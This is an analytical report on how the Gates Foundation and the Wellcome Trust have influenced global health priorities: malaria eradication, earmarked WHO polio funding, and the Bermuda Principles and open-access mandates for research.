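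In January 2017 Bill Gates and Ray Chambers, a UN special envoy, launched the End Malaria Council at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Gates doubles down on malaria eradication with influential new group* (Cheney, 2017) reports that the council had nine members at first, including Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania. They were to use their contacts to build political support, raise money and back new tools. After the earlier malaria forum had presented the goal to specialists, the council took it to people who could influence national budgets.

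### How much of the money is the foundation's

The foundation's budget share depends on whether the field includes only research or also the nets, drugs and health workers that reach patients. For the wider field, UN News (2025) reports global malaria funding of $3.9 billion in 2024. In September 2022 the foundation pledged $912 million over three years to the Global Fund, or $304 million a year. Even if all of that had gone to malaria rather than AIDS or tuberculosis, it would have been 7.8% of the 2024 total. The foundation also makes malaria grants directly, so its share could have been higher, but it was clearly far below half.

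Its share of research was much larger. McNeil (2008), in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, reports that the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year. If the others had stayed at that level, the foundation's share from 2000 to early 2008 would have been:

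s = 150 / (150 + 84) ≈ 64%

The true figure was probably lower, because other funders are likely to have increased their spending too. The March 2008 New York Times article also gives $1.2 billion as the foundation's total spending on malaria, so some of it may not have gone to research. Even so, the foundation alone was spending more each year than the whole field had a decade earlier. Its money was also easier to redirect than most malaria spending, since a country can't easily stop buying nets to try something else.

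### Kochi's complaint

In late 2007 Kochi wrote in a memo to Chan that the foundation's money was crucial but could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". The memo circulated among the heads of several WHO departments and reached The New York Times in February 2008.

According to McNeil's report, Kochi claimed that many leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel". He said their funding was linked, which gave each an interest in protecting the others' work and was making independent reviews of research proposals harder to find. He also claimed that the foundation wanted its favoured research to determine WHO's recommendations. He called its decision-making "a closed internal process" and said that it answered only to itself.

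His example was a treatment called IPTi, which gives babies an older malaria drug when they come in for vaccinations at two, three and nine months. Early studies found it reduced malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare, deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi wrote that when WHO objected, the foundation and scientists it funded responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

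Yamada denied that the foundation second-guessed scientists or held them captive, and said it encouraged outside review. He did not know the details of the IPTi dispute, but said researchers often disagree about what their findings mean for policy. Chan's spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view and that WHO's policies came from committees that also included scientists without Gates money.

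Amir Attaran, a health policy expert, thought Kochi was "dead right" and described "stomach-churning group think" in policy groups that the foundation financed. But Attaran blamed fear of Rabinovich, not of the foundation as a whole. Kochi had previously lost a WHO job on tuberculosis, partly because he offended funders such as the Rockefeller Foundation.

The charge about reviewers is plausible because so much of the research money came from one source that specialists qualified to judge a proposal would often have had the same funder as its author. Figures on how many reviewers held Gates grants, and how they scored other grantees' proposals, would have tested the charge, but McNeil reports none from the memo. The IPTi example is evidence that the foundation fought hard for a treatment it had backed, but not that WHO gave in or that the treatment was a bad idea.

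A later chair of MESA said in Devex's *MESA chair talks next steps in the fight against malaria* that different funders back different kinds of research and that this is their prerogative. This defence is reasonable when a field has several large funders with different interests, but less so when one funder provides most of the new money.

### How convening works on governments

The foundation can't pay for eradication on its own, so it needs governments to pay. *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025) traces how it has sought government support in Britain, Germany and France.

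The foundation begins by setting up a permanent presence in Europe. It opened an office in London in 2010 and one in Berlin in 2018, and it has representatives in Paris, Brussels and Stockholm. Its staff, some of whom have worked in government and consulting, manage grants and work to sustain European support for foreign aid.

They can then get regular access to officials. From 2020 to 2023 the foundation had at least 37 meetings with British ministers or the most senior civil servants, including eight with the prime minister of the day. In 2011 its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that many of his staff were in touch with Britain's aid department as often as every week. In Germany the foundation reported spending €4.1 million on lobbying in 2023 and had 26 staff accredited to deal with politicians.

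Grants inside the same countries give other people a reason to support the shared programme. British organisations received more than $3.5 billion between 1997 and 2024, over half of which went to universities and research institutes. Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Oxford received about $330 million each. Charities, think tanks and newspapers also received money, some of it for advocacy. Save the Children received $59 million for advocacy in Britain from 2011. A minister deciding on the aid budget may therefore hear the case for it from the foundation and from a famous university and a well-known charity that the foundation funds.

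The last step is co-investment, in which a government puts its own money into a project alongside the foundation's. In its 2019–20 report, Britain's aid department listed a partnership with the foundation to reduce the cost of new mosquito nets. In 2011 the foundation promised to match any increase in Germany's donation to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Such deals benefit the foundation as well as the government, whose money goes further and whose ministers get good publicity from appearing with Bill Gates.

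De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues built this account from public records such as meeting lists, lobby registers, partnership agreements and the foundation's grants database. These records are good evidence of whom the foundation met and paid, but they don't show what people said at the meetings or whether a government would have spent the money anyway. They are also uneven. Germany publishes no comparable list of meetings, and for France the search included the foreign ministry's photo library. The British meeting data start a decade after the London office opened, so they can't show whether the office improved access.

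Selection is also a problem, because the foundation chose these countries for being large donors already interested in global health. Their co-investment may reflect those existing traits rather than the foundation's influence. A stronger test would compare them with similar donor countries where the foundation had no office, or follow a particular aid budget before and after a partnership. Interviews would also help, but de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues note that the foundation's staff seem reluctant to give them and that people who depend on its money may not want to criticise it.

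The European offices played no part in WHO's adoption of eradication in 2007, because none of them existed yet. They may have helped the foundation keep governments paying for the shared programmes afterwards. But its influence over governments had limits, as several major donors have deeply cut their aid budgets since 2023.

### Suzman's reply

In a 2023 letter, *Does our foundation have too much influence?*, Gates Foundation chief executive Mark Suzman answered the charge that the foundation sets the world's health agenda. He argued that governments set the agenda when they agreed on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. "As a foundation, we respond to it," he wrote, explaining that the foundation picks the parts where it can help.

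The dates don't fit this well for malaria, because governments adopted those goals in 2015, eight years after the Seattle forum. African leaders had set malaria targets in Abuja in 2000, but these were for wider use of prevention and treatment, with the aim of ending malaria as a public health problem. The foundation was responding to governments when it decided to work on malaria, but the goal of eradication went well beyond what governments had asked for at the time.

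But Suzman also wrote in his letter that the foundation's biggest contribution on malaria may not have been its money, and pointed to Melinda Gates's challenge in 2007. He wrote that the foundation worked backwards from that goal to find the steps that were unlikely to happen without it. He insisted that the foundation would not decide "what research scientists pursue", which is true in that scientists can apply elsewhere. But the foundation called for the goal, paid for the agenda setting out the research needed to reach it, and was a leading funder of that research.

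### Eradication in 2026

Eradication is still the official aim. In its 2020 report, a WHO advisory group that Chan had commissioned in 2016 unequivocally supported the goal of a malaria-free world, according to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*. Experts still disagree about whether eradication is possible in the foreseeable future and when to launch a campaign with a deadline. WHO called for funding for a malaria-free future on World Malaria Day in April 2026. By then it had certified 47 countries as malaria-free, and another 37 had reported fewer than 1,000 cases in 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

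The hardest-hit countries are doing much worse. The world had 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, both slightly more than the year before, and Africa had about 95% of them. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) reported that a WHO official said in October 2026 that Africa was off track on its targets, and that the causes included climate change, resistance and shrinking donor funding. According to allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* (2026), cases have also risen over the past two years in southern Africa, where ministers were planning for elimination before the Seattle forum. This resembles the split between easy and hard places that Tanner and de Savigny worried about, although it doesn't prove that work in the easy places took money from the hard ones.

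### The four tests

The foundation came late to the goal of eliminating malaria from particular places, which WHO and several regions were already pursuing, but it was early to call for global eradication. WHO and those regions might eventually have adopted the larger goal on their own, but the surprise in Seattle suggests that few people there expected to hear it in 2007.

There is strong evidence that others adopted the goal of eradication, but weaker evidence that they changed their spending because of it. WHO, the Roll Back Malaria Partnership and the US president all backed eradication, and none of them depended on the foundation for most of their budget. Spending rose after 2007, but that doesn't show that the new goal caused the increase, because a government would buy many of the same nets for control as for eradication. Research priorities are better evidence, because eradication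 calls for different drugs and vaccines. But the foundation paid for malERA and for much of the research that followed, which makes it harder to tell whether others adopted those priorities independently.

The foundation hasn't withdrawn from malaria, but cuts by other donors have partly tested whether the goal would survive a loss of funding. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes abrupt, far-reaching cuts in international health funding in 2025. The goal remained in place, but the programmes meant to reach it came under heavy strain. Although the foundation had changed the field's goal, it couldn't make governments keep paying for the work.

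Kochi is the clearest case of resistance. He opposed eradication in public and attacked the foundation in writing while running the malaria programme of the agency it most needed to persuade. Chan endorsed the goal anyway and did not reply to his memo. Other doubters mostly voiced their objections in conference hallways. A week after the forum, the head of one Gates-funded organisation joked to a small audience that eradication was "the new marching order" and that they should "go along with it if you want to get funded". Asked about the joke afterwards, he said he did not want to be quoted. At later meetings he stopped joking and repeatedly said that eradication was his organisation's goal. Rabinovich denied that grants depended on agreeing with the Gateses.

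## Gates Foundation and the World Health Organization: a tenth of the income, most of one programme

The Gates Foundation supplies about a tenth of WHO's income and paid for more than half of its polio work in 2022 and 2023, but governments had set the goal of eradicating polio before the foundation existed. This is roughly the reverse of what happened in malaria, where the foundation changed the field's goal while paying for a small part of the work.

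The most detailed account of this money is *Who's leading WHO?*, a Queen Mary University of London study that BMJ Global Health published in October 2025.

### What the grants paid for

The foundation's website has a short record of each grant. The researchers searched more than 36,000 of these records for grants to WHO, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, says they then recorded each grant's value and the diseases, health issues and activities it paid for. They found 640 grants from 2000 to 2024, worth $5.5 billion, or 6.4% of the value of all the foundation's grants.

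| Purpose | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | Over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccines and related projects | $2.9 billion | Over half |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
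| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

The rows overlap because a grant for polio vaccination counts as infectious disease, polio and vaccines. Kennedy and Thakrar's earlier paper, *The Gates Foundation’s grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, found almost the same shares, with 83.3% of the money for infectious diseases and 59.3% for polio. All the money came as earmarked grants, which the recipient may spend only on a purpose the donor names.

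Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, received less than 1%, though that figure depends on how the researchers sorted the grants. CIDRAP also lists $58.5 million for cervical cancer (mostly for work on the virus that causes it and on vaccines), $51.8 million for smoking and $70.7 million for nutrition. Counting all three as work on non-communicable diseases would add only about 3.3% of the total.

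Other grants are hard to sort. In an earlier study of the foundation's grants, McCoy (2009) admitted that his team sometimes had to make "an educated guess" from the description. The team also had only the amounts promised, not what recipients received or spent. A more recent record, the Gates Foundation's *World Health Organization* (2025), describes a $4.5 million grant to improve WHO's project management systems but lists the topic as public awareness and analysis. Such cases have little effect on the polio figure, because polio grants are large and usually easy to recognise.

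### How a tenth can be more than half

The foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023, second only to the United States. In 2022 and 2023 it provided 56.5% of WHO's money for polio. Both figures can be true because the polio programme is much smaller than WHO. With w for a programme's share of the institution's income and p for the funder's share of that programme, the programme adds this much to the funder's share of the whole:

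w × p

A funder with 9.5% of the income could therefore pay for 56.5% of a programme by putting all its money there, as long as the programme takes up less than about 17% of the income (9.5 / 56.5).

WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) allows the same calculation for a single year. The foundation gave $320.9 million, and WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024 (A78/18)* (2025) put total revenue at $3.172 billion, so the foundation's share was 10.1%. Of its money, $202.0 million went into a fund used mainly for polio, which received $711.4 million from all donors. The fund was 22.4% of WHO's revenue and the foundation supplied 28.4% of the fund:

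0.224 × 0.284 ≈ 6.4%

The foundation's other grants made up the remaining 3.7%.

The foundation's 28% share of this fund in 2024 is about half the 56.5% reported for the two previous years. Part of the gap may arise because the fund also covers some work besides polio. The European Investment Bank also put $122.3 million into the fund in 2024, which by itself lowered the foundation's share from 34% to 28%. So the foundation provided most of WHO's polio money in 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't necessarily do so every year.

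The figure of a tenth excludes foundation money that reaches WHO through Gavi, which gave WHO $257.8 million in 2024. The foundation had given Gavi $4 billion by 2020, according to Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder* (2020).

### How earmarked grants change the mix of work

WHO's member countries pay dues, known as assessed contributions, based on their wealth and population. WHO can spend these on anything its members have agreed on. The rest of its revenue is voluntary. Dues made up 75% of revenue in the early 1970s, but voluntary contributions overtook them in the 1990s. By 2025, voluntary contributions made up 83% of WHO's $3.1 billion revenue, according to Think Global Health, and only 8% of those for WHO's main budget were fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

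An earmarked grant doesn't always change what an institution does. If WHO receives $10 million for polio, it can take $10 million of its own money out of polio and spend it on something else. But this works only if it had that much of its own money in polio to begin with. With g for the grant and r for the flexible money already in the programme, spending on the programme must rise by at least:

g − r (or nothing, if r is larger than g)

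Suppose an institution has an income of $100 million and spends $20 million on polio, the share it thinks right. It spreads its flexible money evenly over all its work. A foundation then gives it another $10 million for polio.

| | 75% of income flexible | 15% of income flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible money in polio before the grant | $15 million | $3 million |
| Least it can spend on polio after the grant | $15 million | $27 million |
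| Lowest possible polio share of its $110 million | 14% | 25% |

In the first case, the institution can keep polio at 20% by moving some of its discretionary money to other programmes. In the second, polio's share stays at 25% or more even if the institution moves all of its discretionary money out of polio. The grant is the same size in both cases, but it raises polio's share only where the institution has little discretionary money.

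The second institution still gains from the grant. It can move $3 million out of polio, which leaves $83 million for its other work instead of $80 million. A grant can therefore skew an institution's priorities without taking money from anything else. Other work would suffer if the polio programme took up the best staff's time, or if governments paid less because they thought a foundation would cover the cost. Both are plausible, but a list of grants can't show whether either happened.

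### Do the grants skew WHO's priorities?

The Queen Mary researchers argue that activities donors like receive more money than they need, while activities donors ignore receive too little. They accept that the foundation does no harm when it leaves an area, such as health systems, to others who will pay for it. But when no major donor is interested in an area, it becomes what they call a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. They point to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide.

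WHO's own leaders have described the same problem. In 2014 Margaret Chan, then director-general, said her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests". Her successor reported in WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) that the main part of the budget was 96% funded, but that relying on highly earmarked money had made it harder to direct funds where WHO wanted them.

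This is good evidence that earmarking constrains WHO, but weaker evidence that WHO does too much on polio. Deaths are only a rough guide to what an international agency should spend, because some problems need international coordination more than others. A country can tax tobacco by itself, but it can't keep out a virus that is still circulating in a neighbouring country. The researchers also didn't know how WHO would have spent the same money without conditions, and a claim about skewed priorities depends on that.

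The history of polio eradication also counts against blaming the foundation, which didn't choose the goal. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member countries vote, adopted it in 1988, and the foundation dates from 2000. Governments, WHO, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the UN children's agency UNICEF led the resulting Global Polio Eradication Initiative, according to *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs*. The foundation may well have kept the goal alive through years when governments would have given up, which would be a real influence on WHO.

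The foundation is not alone in earmarking its grants. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, described earmarking as the usual form of voluntary contribution. According to WHO, the United States gave $447.0 million in 2024 and, like the foundation, put none of it into the two most flexible accounts. Germany put about a fifth of its $161.1 million into them. Britain was the main exception, giving 79% of its $239.6 million in the most flexible form. That was 68% of all the money WHO received in that form, so WHO's freedom to choose its own work also depends heavily on one donor.

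*Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?* calls this way of giving "multi-bi" financing, in which donors send money through an international body but decide how it will be used. The paper observes that on the surface this looks like growing support for international cooperation. Most of WHO's large donors give this way, so the foundation accounts for only part of the skew. The Queen Mary researchers largely agree, and mainly blame governments for failing to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs over four decades.

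The foundation's grants to WHO may be a small part of its work, but earlier evidence doesn't suggest that its other grants made up for their focus on polio. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that more than 97% of the foundation's global health money went to infectious diseases, based on grants from 1998 to 2007. The foundation may have broadened its work since then, and it could reasonably fund polio through WHO, which has the staff and authority for it, while paying universities or charities to work on cancer. Even so, grants to universities wouldn't fill a gap in WHO's own budget.

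WHO offered a different defence in its reply to the study, saying that building capacity in one area of health can help others. The polio programme is some evidence for this, since its country staff did much to strengthen health systems in general, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. Some of the $3.2 billion that the researchers counted as polio money therefore paid for broader work, though nobody has measured how much.

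### What happens when the largest donor leaves

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, a process due to take a year. In Associated Press' *Who funds the World Health Organization?* (2025), the United States led the list of donors with $958 million, followed by the foundation with $689 million. The American money was nearly 15% of a $6.5 billion budget, according to The Independent's *Who funds the World Health Organization?* (2025). If nobody replaced it and the foundation gave the same amount as before, the foundation's share would rise from:

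689 / 6,500 ≈ 10.6%

to:

689 / (6,500 − 958) ≈ 12.4%

The foundation would also become WHO's largest donor without spending another dollar.

The change in WHO's accounts has been smaller so far. Revenue in 2025 was about 2% lower than in 2024, partly because WHO had already deducted $335 million from its 2024 figures for contributions it doubted it would receive. If the foundation gave as much in 2025 as the year before, its share of revenue rose only from 10.1% to 10.4%.

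The Gates Foundation's share of WHO's income could rise further. WHO cut its main budget for 2026–27 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. In July 2026 the United States released $600 million for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, but cut WHO off from Gavi's funding, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026). Gavi had supplied 8% of WHO's revenue in 2024. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 would also reduce its global health spending. China now pays the most in dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary giving remained low in 2025.

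For polio the arithmetic is more dramatic. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative planned to cut its budget by 30% in 2026, with Britain and Germany expected to give less, according to Devex. Suppose WHO's polio programme started at $100 million, with the foundation paying $56.5 million as it did in 2022 and 2023. If other donors' cuts reduced the total to $70 million and the foundation paid the same as before, its share would be:

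56.5 / 70 ≈ 81%

But the initiative warned that with less money it would sharply reduce its surveillance for the virus and might be unable to respond at scale to every outbreak. Eradication fails if polio survives anywhere, so the foundation may gain less from funding 81% of a programme that misses outbreaks than 57% of one that finds them.

The same is true of WHO as a whole. Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026) reports that WHO's workforce had shrunk by nearly 10% by the end of 2025 and that it had missed about half its output targets for the year. Losing a remaining donor would hurt an institution more when it is short of money, so that donor can ask for more. But the institution may also be less able to deliver what the donor wants. The foundation has told CIDRAP that governments should be the main funders of WHO and that it hopes its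 own share will shrink.

### The four tests

The timing gives little evidence that the foundation set WHO's agenda. The foundation arrived 12 years after WHO adopted the goal of eradicating polio, and voluntary contributions had overtaken members' dues at WHO before the foundation made its first grant. The foundation did gain access to WHO's members unusually early for a private donor. In 2005 Bill Gates became the first person from outside a government or international body to address the World Health Assembly, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues.

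The evidence that governments have adopted the foundation's priorities is weak. They put $269.6 million into WHO's fund mainly for polio in 2024, more than the foundation did, but they had been committed to eradicating the disease since 1988. Stronger evidence of the foundation's influence would be governments raising their polio spending after the foundation raised its own, without being offered matching money. Britain and Germany have recently been cutting theirs, even though the foundation calls polio a top priority.

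The foundation hasn't withdrawn from polio, but the wider initiative has tried cutting its support in some countries that had eliminated the disease, expecting their governments to put more of their own money into essential health services. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports "little self-investment", and the initiative had to return with substantial resources when outbreaks hit places such as Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The work clearly depended on outside money, but this is weaker evidence of whether the governments shared the goal, because they may have had other priorities or been too poor to take over.

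WHO's members have resisted dependence on donors in general, though not on the foundation in particular. In May 2025 they approved a second consecutive 20% rise in dues (WHO, 2025). The rises are part of a plan to increase dues from 16% of the core budget to 50% by the end of the decade, according to Health Policy Watch. If countries pay, WHO will have more money it can move when a donor earmarks a grant. Payment is far from certain, as 46 countries besides the United States failed to pay their 2025 dues within the year. Even if the plan succeeds, the polio initiative could still depend on the foundation, because its part of WHO's budget is separate from the core.

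## Wellcome Trust: rules on data and publication that other funders adopted

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, has had its widest effect on science through the conditions it attaches to its grants. WHO's donors set conditions too, but in two cases, funders as large as Wellcome or much larger imposed conditions similar to Wellcome's on their own grantees. One condition made scientists release human genome data quickly, and the other made their papers free to read.

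### Large in Britain, small in the world

Wellcome reports spending £1,916 million, or about $2.5 billion, on its charitable work in 2024/25. Whether that makes it a large funder depends on how one defines the field.

For Britain, the UK Health Research Analysis counted awards from 173 public and charitable organisations in 2022. They came to just over £5.0 billion, according to HSC R&D Division, Northern Ireland's health research funder. Wellcome reported £1.4 billion of charitable spending in the year to September 2022, which gives a share of:

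s = 1.4 / 5.0 = 28%

The true share is lower, because Wellcome's £1.4 billion includes grants abroad and work other than research.

For the world, comparing Wellcome with a single foreign funder is enough to show how small it is. If the field were only Wellcome and NIH, with its $47.0 billion, Wellcome's share would be:

s = 2.5 / (2.5 + 47.0) ≈ 5%

The share would be far lower if the total also included every other government, charity and drug company. Wellcome's rules could therefore cover a large part of the world's research only if other funders adopted them.

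### The meeting in Bermuda

The Human Genome Project was a publicly and charitably funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. NIH and the US Department of Energy started it in 1990. Wellcome joined in 1992, partly at the urging of James Watson, who had run NIH's genome programme. An American entrepreneur had tried to hire John Sulston, a leading British sequencer, to do the work privately. Wellcome agreed to pay for Sulston's human sequencing and set up the Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, to house it.

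By 1996, laboratories in several countries were about to start sequencing in earnest, but nobody was coordinating them well. That February, Wellcome called a meeting of about 50 scientists and administrators at a hotel in Bermuda. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes Wellcome as the meeting's primary sponsor and its official Michael Morgan as the organiser and host. NIH and the Department of Energy helped to plan the meeting and decide whom to invite.

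Sulston and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St. Louis, proposed that laboratories release their data every day. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, laboratories would post assembled stretches of more than 1,000 DNA bases on their websites, preferably within a day, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. The existing US rule had allowed them six months to release data.

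The idea came from biologists who study the worm *C. elegans*. They had shared results before publication for years because it helped them catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Releasing human DNA sequences daily would also make it harder for companies to patent genes whose function nobody understood, because a sequence that is already public is no longer new.

Some scientists at the meeting worried about publishing mistakes. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted it and wrote to Waterston that nobody should have to accept "real-time release of raw data". He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines were working properly. Official reports described the vote for the principles as unanimous. Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome centre, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another.

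### How much Bermuda depended on the Americans

The vote was not binding, and many who raised their hands had no authority to commit their funders. The rule became binding when funders wrote it into grants. Wellcome did so in 1996, and on 9 April that year NIH's genome centre required its sequencing grantees to release data "as rapidly as possible". Olson had won one of those grants in January, so the condition applied to him despite his boycott.

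Wellcome and NIH together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. The Sanger Centre produced 30% of the sequence, according to the Sanger Institute's *The Finished Human Genome*, and Wellcome spent £150 million on this work. If each funder's share of the cost matched its share of the output, NIH paid for about 60%, twice Wellcome's share. A rule that covered only the Sanger Centre would have left most of the genome under other funders' policies, while an NIH rule could have covered more than half of it.

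NIH's size also mattered within the US government. Some Department of Energy officials doubted that nightly release was wise, but the department complied by 1998. Aristides Patrinos, who led the department's genome work, recalled that if the department had protested, NIH "could have very easily ignored us".

Germany's research ministry had planned to let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then give a group of German companies three months' privileged access. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a German sequencer who had trained in Sulston's laboratory, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting, the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories. It later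 said its main reason was to keep German scientists as equal members of the project.

Japan received a similar letter in 1998, this time signed by Morgan as well as the Americans. The Japanese funder never adopted a written policy but let its scientists release their data. China had to accept the principles to join in 1999. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (Morgan, 2011) confirms that countries had to agree to stay in the "club". The threat worked because scientists in a country that left would lose their place in the most prestigious project in biology, even though they could still read the public data.

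Wellcome also employed the rule's leading advocate, gave the project a second large funder that supported the rule, and defended the public effort when a competitor appeared. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the genome, release data every three months and sell subscriptions to its database. That year Wellcome raised its commitment from sequencing a sixth of the genome to sequencing a third. The Department of Energy considered working with Celera, but the plan collapsed after Wellcome's leaders found out about it.

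Some laboratories did not keep to the 24-hour rule, and in 1997 were still releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues regard daily release as partly an aspiration, and found that only Wellcome and the genome division of NIH made the principles formal agency policy. Quick release before publication spread much further than the 24-hour deadline, and Wellcome and NIH later extended the approach to other large biology projects.

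### Making papers free to read

Wellcome's interest in journals began partly with a malaria paper. *Funding the Way to Open Access* (Terry, 2005) recounts that a scientist in Africa told Wellcome's director about progress towards a vaccine. The director looked up the paper, which Wellcome had helped pay for, and found that only subscribers could read it. Advisers to Wellcome's library were already worried about the rising price of journals.

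In April 2003 Wellcome and other large funders met in Maryland to discuss open access, which means making papers free for anyone to read online. They agreed to pay the fees that open access journals charge authors, but not to require grantees to make their papers free. According to NCSI's *OA mandated by funding agency* (2005), a mailing-list post, the US House of Representatives and the British House of Commons both recommended in the summer of 2004 requiring publicly funded scientists to put their papers in free archives, but the British government rejected the idea and the US proposal became a request.

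That November the Wellcome Trust (2004) proposed its own requirement. From 1 October 2005, papers from new grants had to be in PubMed Central, a free online archive, or a planned British version within six months of publication. The trust extended the rule to existing grants a year later. In *Open access*, Kiley (2005) announced on Wellcome's behalf that the trust was the first scientific research funder to require this.

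Other funders soon adopted similar rules. *Progress toward Public Access to Science* (Varmus, 2008) lists the UK research councils, the European Research Council and HHMI among those that had recently begun requiring free access within six months to a year. On 7 April 2008, NIH began requiring free access within 12 months, which it had previously only requested. The Gates Foundation adopted its first open access policy in 2015.

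Funders then removed the delay before papers became free to read. In November 2018 Wellcome and the Gates Foundation joined cOAlition S, the group of funders behind the open access principles called Plan S. Wellcome dropped its six-month allowance and required a licence that lets anyone reuse a paper (infoDOCKET, *Wellcome Trust Releases Updated Open Access Policy*, 2018). The new rule applied to articles submitted from January 2021 (University of St Andrews, *Wellcome Trust open access policy*). HHMI joined the coalition in October 2020 and required immediate access from January 2022 (Price, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) Announces Open Access Publishing Policy*, 2020). NIH ended its own 12-month allowance for manuscripts accepted on or after 1 July 2025 (NIH, 2025).

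Some funders have since shifted their attention from journals to preprints, papers that scientists post online without waiting for journal review. The table compares four funders' rules in 2026, drawing on Wellcome's *Open access policy*, HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research*, SPARC's *Funders Roll Out Next Gen Open Policies* and, for NIH, Shaw's *Ready to Publish?* (2026).

| Funder | What must be free to read | Can its money pay journals' open access fees? |
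|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | The published paper or accepted manuscript, on publication, or a preprint if neither is possible | Only at fully open access journals |
| HHMI | A preprint, posted no later than submission to a journal | Only at fully open access journals |
| Gates Foundation | A preprint | Not for individual articles |
| NIH | The accepted manuscript, on publication | Yes, although a proposed federal rule would forbid it |

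NIH may soon move in the same direction as HHMI and the Gates Foundation. On 3 December 2026, Newsroom America (2026) carried an announcement that NIH would propose a draft policy requiring all researchers it supports to share their results as preprints.

### How a grant condition becomes a norm

Wellcome's open access rule began as a contract with its own grantees. A scientist accepts a grant before writing the paper, so the promise to Wellcome nearly always comes before any agreement with a journal. If a journal demanded rights that conflicted with that promise, Wellcome told the author to grant the journal fewer rights, add Wellcome's own paragraph to the journal's contract, or publish elsewhere. By contrast, NIH's voluntary policy at the time depended on the publisher's consent.

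Scientists may not share a paper even when they have the legal right to. HHMI later had its scientists sign a licence that allowed them to put accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central even when the journal charged readers. HHMI's Michele Avissar-Whiting told SPARC that few wanted to take the risk, and that scientists ended up paying large open access fees from their research budgets instead.

A condition is easier to accept when the funder pays the cost of meeting it. In 2021/22 Wellcome gave 38 institutions £7.2 million for open access costs, according to Wellcome's *Open access funding*. That was about 0.5% of its charitable spending that year. Changing how scientists publish can therefore cost a funder far less than changing what they study.

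Grantees also need somewhere to deposit their papers. NIH paid for all of PubMed Central, so Wellcome could demand free access without first building an archive. Wellcome joined the Medical Research Council, the British Heart Foundation and three other organisations in looking for an operator for the British version. Once the archive existed, other funders could adopt the same requirement more cheaply.

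Wellcome also checks whether grantees follow its policy. In August 2023, OA.Report analysed the articles that institutions had reported to Wellcome for 2021/22 and found that 92% complied. The figure could be too high if institutions were more likely to report articles that followed the rules. In extreme cases, Wellcome can refuse new applications or suspend an organisation's funding, according to Imperial College London's *Wellcome OA policy*. HHMI hasn't published a comparable percentage in its policy, but says its 2022 rule made nearly all its published research free to read.

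The last step is for larger funders to adopt the rule. Wellcome funded almost 3,500 papers a year in 2005, while NIH funded about 80,000 in 2008, or 23 times as many. A journal that refused Wellcome's terms would lose a few authors it could easily replace, but many biomedical journals would lose a large part of their content if they refused NIH's. When NIH imposed a similar rule, it made refusal more damaging for journals, which Wellcome was too small to do alone.

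### Did the others follow Wellcome?

The dates are consistent with Wellcome having led other funders, but those funders also had their own reasons to adopt similar rules. For NIH, the strongest rival explanation is pressure from Congress. *Towards Open Access* (Ippolito, Schmidt and colleagues, 2005) traces NIH's voluntary policy to a 2004 request from the House Appropriations Committee, which was concerned about the cost of journals and public access to taxpayer-funded research. The House had recommended a requirement several months before Wellcome announced its plan, though NIH did not impose one until 2008.

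NIH's move to immediate access in 2025 also had a domestic cause. Shaw describes it as part of new requirements across US federal agencies, many of which had allowed a 12-month delay. Wellcome had dropped its own delay years earlier, but so had the other members of cOAlition S.

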